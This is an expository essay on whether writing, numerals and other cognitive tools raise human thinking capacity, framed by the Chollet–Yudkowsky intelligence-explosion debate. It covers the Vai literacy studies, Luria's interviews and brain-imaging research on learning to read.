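# How far writing, notation and computers have improved human thinking itself

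## Do tools improve the mind or only its surroundings?

A cognitive tool is a human-made object or system that helps people think, such as a script, a numeral system, a map, an abacus or a computer. Psychologists more often call it a "cognitive artifact". In *Cognitive Artifacts*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins counts even a shopping list or a string around the finger as one. With such tools people keep accounts, navigate oceans and do sums that few could do unaided. How these tools affect their users is harder to establish. A tool might make a lasting improvement to the user's mind, or it might leave the mind as it was and give it better surroundings to work in.

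Psychologists and anthropologists have long asked whether tools improve the mind or only its surroundings, and the question has come up again in a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines. It could then design a machine better than itself, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started from Good's argument and asked more narrowly how much further improvement each improvement in thinking produces.

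Broadly, an intelligence explosion is a process in which a mind improves its own ability to improve itself, so that its capability rises very fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe AI advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. Self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) also allows that it may only speed up progress by some multiple, or that its gains may soon dwindle.

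### Chollet's claim and Yudkowsky's reply

Some sceptics answer Good by pointing to human history. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, argued that human intelligence is "largely externalized", meaning that most of it lies in civilization rather than in the brain. In his view, books, mathematics, science, computers and the internet provide much of that intelligence, and each brain is a module in the larger system. He argued that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence and cannot catch up later. He added that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few mentally demanding problems.

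Chollet then argued that if the ability to solve problems, including the ability to design AI, lies mostly in external tools, and people use those tools to make better ones, then civilization has long been a self-improving system. On this view, a better brain, biological or artificial, would be one more improved part of that system and would not change its character. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang took much the same position in *The New Yorker* in 2021. According to de Vries in *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang attributes recursive self-improvement to civilization as a whole rather than to individuals.

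Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He accepted that civilization contains a feedback loop, but pointed out that a nuclear weapon does too, and that the word "self-improving" loses its use if it covers every process with positive feedback, fast or slow. He also disputed what the children raised in the wild can prove. The visual cortex does not develop well in a child who never sees, but this does not mean that the environment stores everything the brain needs for sight. The brain could evolve to depend on light because light was reliably present, and the same is true of other people. Children's need for an upbringing therefore doesn't show how much of intelligence is in their surroundings.

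Yudkowsky's main claim about history is that people have never redesigned the brain. They learn and practise, which he does not deny changes the brain physically, and they have invented methods, such as science, that improve the search for further methods. But he notes that nobody could use the benefits of agriculture, science or computers to produce larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms in the neural circuitry. The brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An instruction to test one's ideas by experiment is a powerful invention, he argues, but only for a brain that can already follow it, which a chimpanzee's cannot.

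Chollet and Yudkowsky both accept that tools help to make better tools. Chan and colleagues agree, citing computer chips that run better software for designing chips. In their account, an intelligence explosion would differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation would be done by AI systems themselves. Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about bottlenecks and the speed of past growth, but part of their disagreement depends on a simpler factual question, which is what tools have done to people. If writing or numerals raised the general limits of the mind, then people have used their inventions to improve their own brains, at least to some degree. If the tools did not change those limits, Yudkowsky's premise stands, though Chollet could still reply that the limits of a single brain were never what held people back.

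### Four tests for a cognitive tool

"Improving the mind" can mean several things, and a tool may do one without the others. Four tests distinguish them: removal, transfer, capacity and reinvestment.

The simplest test is the removal test, which takes the tool away to see whether the gain survives. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), uses the example of 1,237 × 456. A person with a calculator has the answer almost at once, and the same person without it probably has no answer. A calculator's procedure is hidden, so its user has nothing to copy. An abacus's procedure is visible in the movement of its beads, and a practised user can go through the same movements in imagination. This is internalization, which means learning a tool so well that one can run its procedure in one's head.

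Danaher took the contrast from David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, who set it out in Nautilus. Krakauer calls tools like the abacus "complementary" and tools like the calculator or satellite navigation "competitive". People who lose a competitive tool are, in his words, "no better than when we started". He suggests that people who practiced with almost any ancient tool could eventually do without it. This is probably too broad, because Krakauer himself describes lists, indexes and encyclopedias as what people turn to when there is too much to memorize, and people don't memorize an encyclopedia by consulting it. His distinction is useful, but his essay relies on examples and has no measurements, so it doesn't settle which tools belong in which category.

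Educational psychologists had drawn a similar distinction earlier. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated changes in performance that occur only while a person is using a tool from more general and longer-lasting changes. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, calls the former effects "with" a technology and the latter effects "of" it. He shows how one object can have both with the example of a student who keeps careful notes on medieval history. The student can draw facts from the notebook when writing an essay, but only while the notebook is available. Organizing the notes also helps the student understand and remember the material better, even after the notebook is gone.

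Perkins would object to judging tools only by the removal test. He argues that, for many purposes, it matters how easily a person can get at a piece of knowledge, and hardly matters whether it is stored inside or outside the head. An engineer designing a bridge uses tables of material strengths, drawings and design software, and judging the engineer without them would mean judging a way of working that never produces bridges. This is a fair point about performance. A tool that fails the removal test may still be enormously valuable, even though it has not been shown to have changed its user.

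The transfer test is whether a gain extends to tasks that differ from those practised. Suppose a child trains on the abacus and can afterwards add long columns of figures without it. The gain has survived the removal of the abacus, but it is still a gain in adding. If the child also became better at geometry, or at following a complicated argument, that would be transfer. We cannot assume transfer, because people can know something and still not think of it when it would help. Perkins reviews research on such "inert knowledge", which students recall for a fill-in-the-blank quiz but do not think of in real use.

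Comparisons between users and non-users can also mislead. Perkins cites studies of students who wrote with word processors. The software made it easy to reorganize a whole text, but the students used it mainly to correct spelling and grammar and to print clean copies. Experienced writers did use it to restructure their drafts, but they had already been doing that by hand, more painfully. Someone who compared only the finished drafts might credit the word processor with a skill the better writers already had. A sound test of transfer therefore needs people who were alike before some of them took up the tool.

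A basic capacity is a general limit of the mind, as opposed to a learned skill. Working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds, matters most for cognitive tools. To multiply 47 by 36 mentally, a person must remember 1,410 (47 × 30) while working out 282 (47 × 6), and then add the two. Many people forget the first number before they can add the second, and writing it down solves that problem. The capacity test is whether a tool has raised such a limit or given people a way around it.

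In the multiplication example, the paper clearly provides a way around the limits of short-term memory. Perkins makes a similar point about learners. These limits can put some concepts out of reach, and well-designed surroundings can bring them within reach by acting as a substitute memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a stronger version of the point from Hutchins. A shopping list helps with a memory task by letting the shopper use other skills, in this case reading, but the shopper's memory does not change.

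A gain can pass the removal test without any increase in the underlying capacity. A person who learns to group digits into familiar dates will repeat longer strings of digits than before, without any aid, but may do no better with random letters because the grouping is a skill specific to digits. To show that memory capacity itself had grown, researchers would need to find improvement across several kinds of material, including kinds for which the person had learned no such technique.

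Reinvestment means using one gain in thinking ability to produce the next. A tool passes the reinvestment test if it helps people make the next tool that improves thinking; general usefulness is not enough. In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008), Yudkowsky grants that the computer mouse raised productivity but thinks it did little to help people raise productivity further.

A tool can pass the reinvestment test and fail the other three. Chip-design software helps engineers make faster chips, which then run better design software. Yet an engineer who loses the software loses most of the benefit, and nobody supposes that using it enlarges working memory. Chollet has this kind of loop in mind. Yudkowsky is concerned with a mind that could raise its own basic capacities and use the increase to raise them again, which would pass both the capacity and reinvestment tests.

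### The reinvestment factor

Passing the reinvestment test is a matter of degree, and the degree determines whether the gains die away or keep growing. The reinvestment factor, k, is the number of further units of improvement that each unit produces. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an optimizing compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run and makes the translated program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile itself.

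Having a compiler optimize itself repeatedly ordinarily achieves little. The new compiler does the same job as the old one in less time, so when it compiles itself again it produces the same result. Further passes can help if the compiler has a time limit and runs out of time before it has tried every possible speedup. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, so it can search 20% more before the limit. If the speedups it finds are proportional to the searching it does, the second pass makes it 24% faster than the original, and the third makes it 24.8% faster. Each pass adds a fifth as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 25%.

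Here k is 0.2, because each point gained brings a fifth of a further point. When k is below 1, the sum of all the gains has a simple form:

total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − k)

For the compiler that is 20% ÷ 0.8, or 25%. When k is below 1, the total is finite but gets larger as k approaches 1. At k = 1, each gain produces another of the same size, so the total keeps rising by equal steps. Above 1, each gain is larger than the last and growth is exponential. The table follows a first gain of 20% for several values of k, counting that gain as round one.

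| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 130% | 199% | 200% |
| 1.0 | 200% | 1,000% | none |
| 1.1 | 319% | about 23,300% | none |

The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by a factor of about two and a half after ten rounds and by a factor of more than a hundred after fifty. A short run of improvements is therefore weak evidence about whether k is above or below 1. The table also uses a constant k, but k is unlikely to stay constant for long. People and programs tend to find the easy improvements first, so k may start above 1 and later fall below it.

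The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Yudkowsky recounts how Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made critical reaction in Chicago in December 1942. They drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value, as it should when k is below 1. After one more pull, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reaction down, though k was only 1.0006. Fermi had calculated beforehand which layer of uranium would make this possible. Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to make a comparable calculation for minds, and he says he is not arguing from the analogy. He hopes only to learn roughly whether k for a given kind of self-improvement is well below 1, about 1 or far above it.

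The Chicago pile also shows that the speed of growth depends on more than k. The reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of neutrons emerge late. Had k been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Ord calls the time one cycle of a feedback loop takes its generation time, and thinks that models of AI progress have neglected it. Generation time varies enormously among cognitive tools. Decades may pass before any of the people who learn a script or numeral system as children improves on it, whereas Chan and colleagues note that a company can put an improved AI system to work on further research almost immediately.

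## Writing and reasoning: the Vai study

According to the literacy thesis, writing, especially alphabetic writing, gave people a new ability to think abstractly and logically. If this is true of individuals, writing passes the transfer test. Someone who learns to read and write should reason better about matters unrelated to reading, even without a text to look at.

### The literacy thesis

The best-known statement of the thesis is *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), by the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt. It starts from how people without written records remember the past. Around 1900 the Gonja of northern Ghana said that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler of the whole state. Two of those divisions then disappeared, and when the Gonja told the story sixty years later, they said the founder had five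 sons.

The Tiv of Nigeria kept long genealogies, which they cited in court when they argued about rights and duties. British officials wrote the genealogies down, and forty years later the Tiv told the officials' successors that the written versions were wrong. The officials thought they had a factual record. In Goody and Watt's view, the Tiv had kept adjusting their genealogies to fit current relations between families, and had not noticed because they had no older version to check.

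Goody and Watt argued that the alphabet ended this quiet adjustment in Greece. Once the Greeks had written down Homer's poems, between 750 and 650 BC, readers could compare passages and see where they disagreed. Around 500 BC the writer Hecataeus called many of the Greeks' stories ridiculous and offered versions he believed. Goody and Watt saw the same critical habit behind Greek history, philosophy and logic. They judged the syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, to be "clearly dependent upon writing". They rejected the idea that people without writing have a "primitive mind". Instead, they credited much of the Greek achievement to a script ordinary citizens could learn.

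Supporters of the thesis proposed several ways in which writing might affect reasoning. A text stays still, unlike speech, and in a passage that appears in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody argues that people can therefore stand back from it and examine it without having to worry so much about remembering it. Layout may matter too, because a person who draws up a table has to decide which column each entry belongs in, while a speaker can leave the question open. In *Unpackaging literacy*, the psychologists Scribner and Cole (1978) trace to Goody the idea that such graphic forms encourage distinctive skills of classification.

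The psychologist David Olson emphasized that readers, unlike listeners, have only the words and can't ask what the author means, so writers must make their meaning explicit. He thought that literate people come to treat meaning as something in the text itself, and can then draw a conclusion from the wording alone, without asking whether the premises are true. Other scholars tied the thesis to particular periods. Eric Havelock argued that the alphabet changed the basic forms of human memory in Greece after Homer, and Walter Ong linked a new kind of intellectual inquiry to the printing press.

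Plato had worried that writing would do harm. In his dialogue *Phaedrus*, which Goody and Watt quote at length, an Egyptian king rebukes the god who invented writing, arguing that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories and will seem to know a great deal while understanding little. The god has found, he says, "a recipe not for memory, but for reminder". Socrates adds that a text cannot explain itself, because a reader with a question finds only the same words again.

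The king is in effect predicting that, in a removal test, readers without their books would remember less than if they had never learned to read. Plato supported this with a fable, though he wrote down his own philosophy. Writing also may not have weakened memory quickly. Olson noted in *Language, Literacy and Mind* (2009) that Greek and Roman readers had no good way of finding a passage in a text, so they went on memorizing. Plato's worry is more plausible where people can look things up quickly.

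### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led two expeditions to villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia to study how changes in a society affect thinking. The Soviet state was collectivizing farms and opening schools there. Luria had planned the work with his colleague Lev Vygotsky, and both expected new ways of living to bring new ways of thinking. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, during which the interviewers gradually introduced problems that resembled the riddles the villagers already knew.

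In one task, the researchers showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which were alike. The expected answer leaves out the log, because the other three are tools. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, insisted that all four belonged together, since tools are no use without wood. When the interviewer told him that another man had left out the log, Rakmat said the man probably had plenty of firewood.

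The syllogisms became the best-known part of the work. An interviewer told a 37-year-old villager that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man answered that there are different sorts of bears. When the interviewer repeated the problem, he said that he had seen a black bear and never any other kind, and explained, "We always speak only of what we see". When the interviewer pressed him on what the words implied, he said he might believe an old man who had seen a white bear, but he had not seen one himself and could not say. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears there must be white, but the older man did not change his answer.

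People with some education drew the conclusion at once. Luria decided that the illiterate villagers had not learned to use syllogisms to draw conclusions, though he found that they reasoned well and logically about things they knew at first hand. Soviet critics thought his results could be read as an insult to the villagers, and the book did not come out until 1974.

The villager in the bear interview may have been consistently applying a rule of his own, which was not to vouch for anything he had not seen. Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English translation, suspected that people like the educated villagers were applying ways of thinking they already had to a new kind of problem, rather than gaining new ones. Some of Luria's evidence supports this. When he asked whether cotton could grow in cold, damp England, some villagers refused to answer because they had never been there. After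 a long discussion, the interviewers asked them to go by the words alone, and they reluctantly gave the right answer. Olson likewise thinks the bear problem calls for a school habit of attending to the exact wording, and he regards the ability to reason as universal.

Even if Luria was right that thinking had changed, his comparison couldn't show what had changed it. Two of his five groups, one of women and one of peasants who farmed on their own, were illiterate and lived in remote villages. The other three were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, activists on collective farms, and students at a teachers' school. The activists had been to school briefly, but they had also spent their working lives planning production and dealing with many other people, and many could barely read. The women on the kindergarten courses had almost no training in literacy. Reading, schooling and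 new kinds of work had arrived together, and Luria attributed the change mostly to people's new activities, especially formal schooling.

Patricia Greenfield's research with Wolof children in Senegal in the 1960s had a similar problem. Children who went to school shifted more readily between sorting by colour, shape and use, and explained their choices better, than children who did not. Greenfield suggested that written language had freed their thinking from its immediate context, but they had also learned much at school besides writing.

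### A script learned outside school

To separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, researchers needed adults who could read but had never been to school. Scribner and Cole found such adults among the Vai, a mostly Muslim farming people in northwestern Liberia. They did their fieldwork between 1973 and 1978 with Luria's expedition in mind, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (2018), Spinuzzi's summary of the book they later published.

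The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Each of its roughly 200 characters represents a syllable. In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) estimated that 20 to 25 percent of Vai men could read and write it. A friend or relative usually taught the script in two weeks to two months, using lists of names and personal letters. Learners commonly finished by writing a letter without errors. They did not have to master specialised knowledge, and they lived much as their neighbours did.

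Some Vai read other scripts. Boys learned to recite and copy the Qur'an in Arabic, most of them without understanding the language, while government and mission schools taught English. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of the research programme from Cole's laboratory, gives the literacy rates as about 16 percent for Arabic and 6 percent for English. The researchers could therefore compare people who had learned to read in different ways with people who could not read.

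In the first stage, more than 700 adults answered questionnaires and took tests. Some tasks came from earlier research in Liberia that had shown an effect of schooling. Others were sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those on which Greenfield and Olson had based their ideas about writing. People with more years of school did better, particularly when they had to explain their answers. People who could read only the Vai script did not differ significantly from nonliterates on any of these measures. LCHC reports that Qur'anic literacy did not substitute for schooling either.

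People chose whether to learn the script rather than being assigned to, so readers and nonreaders may have differed beforehand. The most obvious bias, though, would have favoured the literacy thesis. Literate people had high status among the Vai, so quicker or more ambitious people may have been more likely to learn the script. In that case, readers should have scored higher even if learning the script had not improved their thinking. The tests could have missed a small benefit, but they would have been unlikely to miss the general transformation that some theorists had described. The schooling result is more open to this kind of bias, because the families who sent children to school may have differed from those who did not.

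Scribner and Cole next tested the narrower idea that reading and writing make people more aware of language. They asked people to define words, to distinguish an object from its name, to reason from syllogisms and to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai literates did slightly better on some tasks, most consistently on explaining the errors. But the scores on different tasks had almost no correlation with one another, which counts against the idea that writing had raised a single, general awareness of language. The researchers attributed the grammar result, more modestly, to Vai literates' habit of discussing whether a phrase in a letter was "proper" Vai.

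### What the script's readers did better

After a year of mostly null results, Scribner and Cole changed their method. They watched how people used the script and worked out which skills this required. They then designed tasks that required the same skills but had different content.

Vai literates used the script most often for letters. They sent and received between one and forty a month, many of which arrived by taxi. They also used it to keep business accounts and to record who gave what at a funeral, so that the family could return the gifts. The letters followed a set form. In one from 1964, a man who needs $40 to pay his timber sawyers begins with greetings, then writes, "This is your information. I am asking you to do me a favor." A farmer told the researchers that a writer must first make the reader understand that he is informing him through words.

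To test whether this habit extended beyond letters, the researchers taught people a simple board game with very little verbal explanation. Two players raced counters over a board of eight coloured stripes, drawing coloured chips from a cup to determine each move. Each learner then explained the game, without the board or pieces, to someone who did not know it, and dictated a letter about it to someone far away. Men who could read the Vai script gave much more of the relevant information than people who could not read, and described the materials better, both face to face and in the letter. They almost always began with a general description, such as that it was a game in which "two people take a race and one of them wins".

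The second task was based on the difficulty of reading Vai. The script does not mark tone, which distinguishes spoken words, and writers vary in how they show vowel length. They also do not leave spaces between words. A reader therefore says a string of syllables aloud repeatedly, varying the tones and lengths until the syllables form words that make sense, while keeping the separate syllables in mind.

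The researchers played recordings of a native speaker slowly reading Vai sentences, some with pauses between words and others with pauses between syllables. Listeners had to repeat each sentence and answer a question about its meaning. Experience with the script made no difference when the pauses fell between words, but when they fell between syllables, advanced readers did better than everyone else, including people who had been reading for fewer years.

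In both tasks, the benefit persisted without a text. Skills also transferred to some extent, from writing letters to explaining a game aloud and from reading to listening. But neither task suggests that the script had raised a basic capacity. If reading it had enlarged working memory, advanced readers would probably have done better with the word-by-word sentences too. Their advantage appeared only when they had to combine syllables, as they did whenever they read a letter.

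LCHC describes a further test that used picture puzzles. In one, the researchers showed people a chicken and a paddle and asked what place the pictures represented. The answer was "waterside", because the Vai words for "chicken" and "paddle", slightly altered, combine to make that word. Vai literates were very good at such puzzles, while nonliterates solved about half of them. Literates had the clearest advantage on picture sentences that required several changes of sound. Across the study, the more closely a task resembled what people did with the script, the more clearly literacy affected the result.

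Self-selection is a more serious problem for these positive findings than for the null results. Good communicators may have been keener to write letters. Advanced readers did better than less experienced ones, which fits the view that practice built the skill, but people with a good ear for syllables may also have kept reading for longer. But a general difference in ability is a poor explanation, since it should also have shown up in sorting and reasoning. On every task, including those on which literates did best, some nonliterates scored highly.

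Schooling, too, may have taught particular skills. Cole and his colleagues Donald Sharp and Charles Lave studied this in Yucatán, Mexico, where schools had existed long enough for them to compare people of many ages and levels of education. LCHC reports that schooled and unschooled people did equally well on problems that depended on everyday relations between things. Schooled people did better when a problem required sorting into abstract categories, but the difference disappeared when the researchers made the categories explicit. Scribner and Cole suggested that pupils get a lot of practice in treating a problem as an example of a general type. Intelligence tests reward some of the same habits, such as defining words, which may be one reason schooling raises IQ scores.

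### What remains of the thesis

In 2009 Olson, by then one of the thesis's longest-standing defenders, wrote that it had held up "not too well". He accepted the anthropologist Ruth Finnegan's conclusion that no firm line separates the oral from the written, since people can say almost anything they can write. Literacy campaigns had also brought less social change than their backers hoped. According to Dawda's *The Literacy Hypothesis and Cognitive Development* (2006), the historian Harvey Graff showed that societies could have literacy without the effects theorists had attributed to it. Postill recounts that the anthropologist Maurice Bloch found Goody's version of the thesis Eurocentric and deterministic.

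John Halverson of the University of California, Santa Cruz, criticized the claims about thinking more directly in *Olson on literacy*. Olson had proposed that literacy produced explicit, self-contained prose, the ability to tell data from interpretation, and a richer language for talking about language. He had also proposed that science depended on all three. The Vai evidence gives some support to the first proposal, because letter-writers explained the game more explicitly. It counts against the idea that literacy by itself brings a general awareness of language.

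Goody's defenders reply that the Vai study didn't test the claim that matters. Ungureanu (2013), in *On Goody, his critics, and beyond*, argues that Goody was mostly writing about whole societies. Goody compared their religions, laws and economies, and typically found differences of degree, such as more formal legal procedures where people used writing. On this reading, testing individual villagers can't refute his claim, because a record that lasts for centuries can change what a society can do even if each person who consults it reasons no better or worse than before.

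The Vai were also a poor match for classical Athens. Scribner and Cole found that the Vai kept their texts private and rarely circulated them, and they seldom came across writing that examined an idea or argued for one. Of the literates they interviewed, 78 percent had never exchanged a letter with a stranger. Goody and Watt had based their case on written criticism that other people read and answered, which Vai literacy hardly involved. Scribner and Cole accepted that new kinds of reasoning might historically have needed writing to emerge. But once those existed, a teacher could pass them on in conversation, so new learners would not necessarily need writing to acquire them. They also expected broader benefits where people use writing for many purposes.

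Dawda makes a stronger defence, arguing that literacy is necessary for certain kinds of thought but not sufficient to produce them. This is compatible with the lack of a general benefit among Vai literates. It is harder to reconcile with the high scores of some nonliterates, unless the kinds of thought Dawda means are more demanding than anything in the tests.

The evidence for the historical version of the thesis has the same weakness as Luria's interviews. Greece adopted the alphabet at a time of reviving trade, loosely organized politics and cheaper writing material, so it is hard to say which of these brought about its philosophy. Goody and Watt conceded that the evidence might never settle the matter. They also noted that about six centuries passed between the Hebrews' adoption of a script and the publication of an official text of the Torah, so a script did not quickly produce a reading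 public.

The Vai study contradicts the claim that literacy by itself makes individuals more abstract or logical thinkers, even though learning to read measurably changes the brain. Two more limited claims still hold. Individuals who practice a particular kind of writing build skills that carry over to closely related tasks. In societies with schools, libraries and a habit of public argument, writing lets people compare, correct and add to what earlier generations thought. The effect on societies passes the reinvestment test because people can use a corrected text to produce the next one, and it doesn't require any reader to have a larger working memory or a better brain.

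## Learning to read and the brain

Writing is little more than 5,000 years old, and until recently most people never learned to read. Natural selection has therefore had almost no time to produce a part of the brain for reading. Yet when skilled readers of any script see a word they can read, nearly the same small patch of cortex becomes active. This patch, called the visual word form area, is on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back.

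The best-known explanation is that reading reuses a brain area that evolved to recognize other things. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed this in 2007 and called it neuronal recycling. In people who can't read, the area responds to faces, tools and other shapes. Its connections probably matter too. In *Impact of literacy on the functional connectivity of vision and language*, López-Barroso, Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues (2020) found that in more literate adults, the area's activity is more closely tied to a network in the frontal and parietal lobes, and less closely to one of the visual networks. They describe the area as a bridge between vision and language.

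*The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) reports a study in which ten six-year-olds had their brains scanned six or seven times, before and during their first year of school. Words began to activate the visual word form area as the children learned to read, while responses to other kinds of picture stayed largely the same.

Dehaene also suggested that scripts have avoided letters that look like faces or houses because this patch of cortex handles such images poorly. That claim now looks too strong. According to *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, adults can learn the basics of reading an alphabet whose letters are pictures of houses or faces, though they tend to read it more slowly than one with ordinary letter shapes.

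### Adults who learned to read late

Most early brain-imaging studies of illiteracy compared people who had been to school with people who had not, so, like Luria, they could not separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. In 2010 Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, added a group who had missed school but learned to read as adults. They scanned 63 people in Portugal and Brazil: 10 who were illiterate, 22 who had learned to read as adults, and 31 who had learned at school as children. Eleven of those 31 had a similar social and economic background to the illiterate group.

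The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where neurons are active. Participants looked at written sentences, strings of letters, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech. They also heard instructions to press a button or do a simple sum. All the groups showed the same brain responses to these instructions, so inattention or confusion among the illiterate participants is unlikely to explain the other results.

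The better people read, the more strongly their visual word form area responded to letters, and reading performance accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in this response. Written sentences also activated almost the whole left-hemisphere network for spoken language. Readers' visual cortex responded more strongly to every kind of picture, and its earliest stage responded more to horizontal checkerboards, which lie where a line of print would. Speech produced about twice as much activity in readers' planum temporale, a region that processes speech sounds. When people had to judge whether a spoken item was a real word, readers' visual word form area also became active, probably because they were calling up the spelling.

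Nearly all of these effects appeared in the late learners, so the brain can make most of these changes in adulthood. However, the Brazilian late learners used a wider network than skilled readers, including parietal regions associated with slow, effortful reading.

If reading takes over part of the visual cortex, it might make people worse at whatever that part did before. Dehaene and colleagues found a slightly weaker response to faces in readers' visual word form area, mainly in people who had learned to read as children. But the spots that responded most to faces were no less active, and the response was weaker only in the cortex around them.

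Later research has found even less sign that learning to read weakens how the brain handles other images. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, studied Indian adults ranging from completely illiterate to highly literate and found no shrinkage in the brain's responses to other images. In a randomized trial, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, five-year-olds had lessons in either reading or spoken language. The two kinds of lesson changed the visual cortex differently, but with no clear trade-off between responses to words and responses to faces or objects. A review by Huettig and Hulstijn (2024), *The Enhanced Literate Mind Hypothesis*, found no evidence that illiterate people recognize faces better than literate people and some evidence that they do worse.

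### Scanning people before and after they learn

The 2010 study compared different people at one time, so it could not prove that reading had caused the differences. Teaching people to read and scanning them before and after gives stronger evidence. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues did this in two villages near Lucknow in northern India for *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates* (2017). They assigned illiterate adults, nearly all of them women, alternately to a six-month course in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, or to no course. On average, the 21 learners in the final analysis knew 10 of the 46 basic characters before the course and 34 after it, and the number of words they could read on an 86-word test rose from about half a word to seven. The nine people without lessons did not improve.

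The researchers scanned people resting with their eyes closed. After the course, activity in the learners' visual cortex was more closely synchronized with activity in parts of the thalamus and brainstem that help direct attention and eye movements. Learners whose brains changed more tended to have learned more, although the correlations were modest, at 0.40 for letters and 0.38 for words.

The evidence is weaker than Nautilus suggested when it reprinted the press release under a headline saying that learning to read in one's thirties "profoundly transforms the brain". Fifty-one people began the study, but 18 did not complete the scans and three others moved too much in the scanner. The researchers knew who had taken the course when they analysed the data. Skeide and colleagues acknowledge that, because the comparison group received no training, practice with any intricate symbols might have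 had the same effect. There appears to be no published correction, but also no direct replication.

A second analysis, apparently of much the same group of villagers, supports one part of the 2010 results but not another. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How does literacy affect speech processing?*, report that the visual word form area responded more to written sentences after the course, with no such change in people who had not taken it. But the learners' response to speech did not increase, and in a comparison of 91 adults, fluent readers responded to speech no more strongly than illiterate people. The connection between an area for speech sounds and one involved in handwriting did grow. The script may explain why the speech results differ from those of 2010, since a Devanagari character usually stands for a whole syllable, while the Portuguese and Brazilian participants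 had learned letters for single sounds.

*Why did humans surpass all other primates?* cites a scanning study that found more grey matter in several brain regions in late learners than in illiterate adults. Grey matter can thicken without new neurons, because existing neurons can grow more branches and connections. The same article describes a study that counted neurons in and around the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in the preserved brains of men who had died without cognitive decline. Men with at least eight years of school had no more neurons there than men with four years or fewer. This fits Yudkowsky's account, in which learning physically changes the brain but not its basic design.

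### Hearing separate sounds

Most people who read an alphabet can easily say "farm" without its first sound, which requires treating the "f" as a separate sound. In 1979 the psychologist José Morais and his colleagues found that illiterate adults had great difficulty with such tasks. As Huettig and Hulstijn explain, people come to notice syllables and rhymes without teaching, but need reading lessons to become aware of single speech sounds, or phonemes. Readers seem to become aware of whatever units their script represents, which also fits the Vai readers' skill with syllables.

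Reading affects ordinary listening too. *Language Experience Predicts Eye Movements During Online Auditory Comprehension* describes experiments in which Hindi speakers heard a sentence while looking at four pictures. University students looked early at an object whose name began with the same sounds as the word they were hearing. Adults with low literacy did not, but they did look at objects related to the word in meaning.

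Readers also do better at repeating a series of spoken items in order. Baycrest, a research hospital in Toronto, suggests in its account of a recent study that greater sensitivity to speech sounds strengthens short-term verbal memory. Of all the effects of reading, this improvement in memory comes closest to passing the capacity test. But a person who hears the sounds of a word more distinctly might remember more words without having a larger memory store, and the benefit would then not extend to shapes or locations.

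In vision, the clearest benefit is a similarly narrow one, the ability to tell mirror images apart. The visual system ordinarily treats an object and its mirror image as the same thing, and a reader has to overcome this to tell "b" from "d". Illiterate adults are very poor at distinguishing mirror images, and literate adults are much better. But *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* reports that a large study of English-speaking children found no effect of reading on broad tests of visual skill.

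### Comparing literate and illiterate adults

Grammar provides some of the better evidence that reading improves people's handling of spoken language. Dąbrowska, Pascual and colleagues (2023), in *Literacy-related differences in morphological knowledge*, describe an earlier experiment in which older Spanish-speaking women heard phrases such as "the boy that the girl is pushing" and chose the matching picture from two. Women who had learned to read as children were right 84 percent of the time, late learners 66 percent, and women still learning to read 51 percent, which is no better than guessing. All three groups understood "the boy that is pushing the girl" almost perfectly, so they had understood the task. Phrases like the first one are more common in writing than in speech, and a reader who gets lost in one can reread it.

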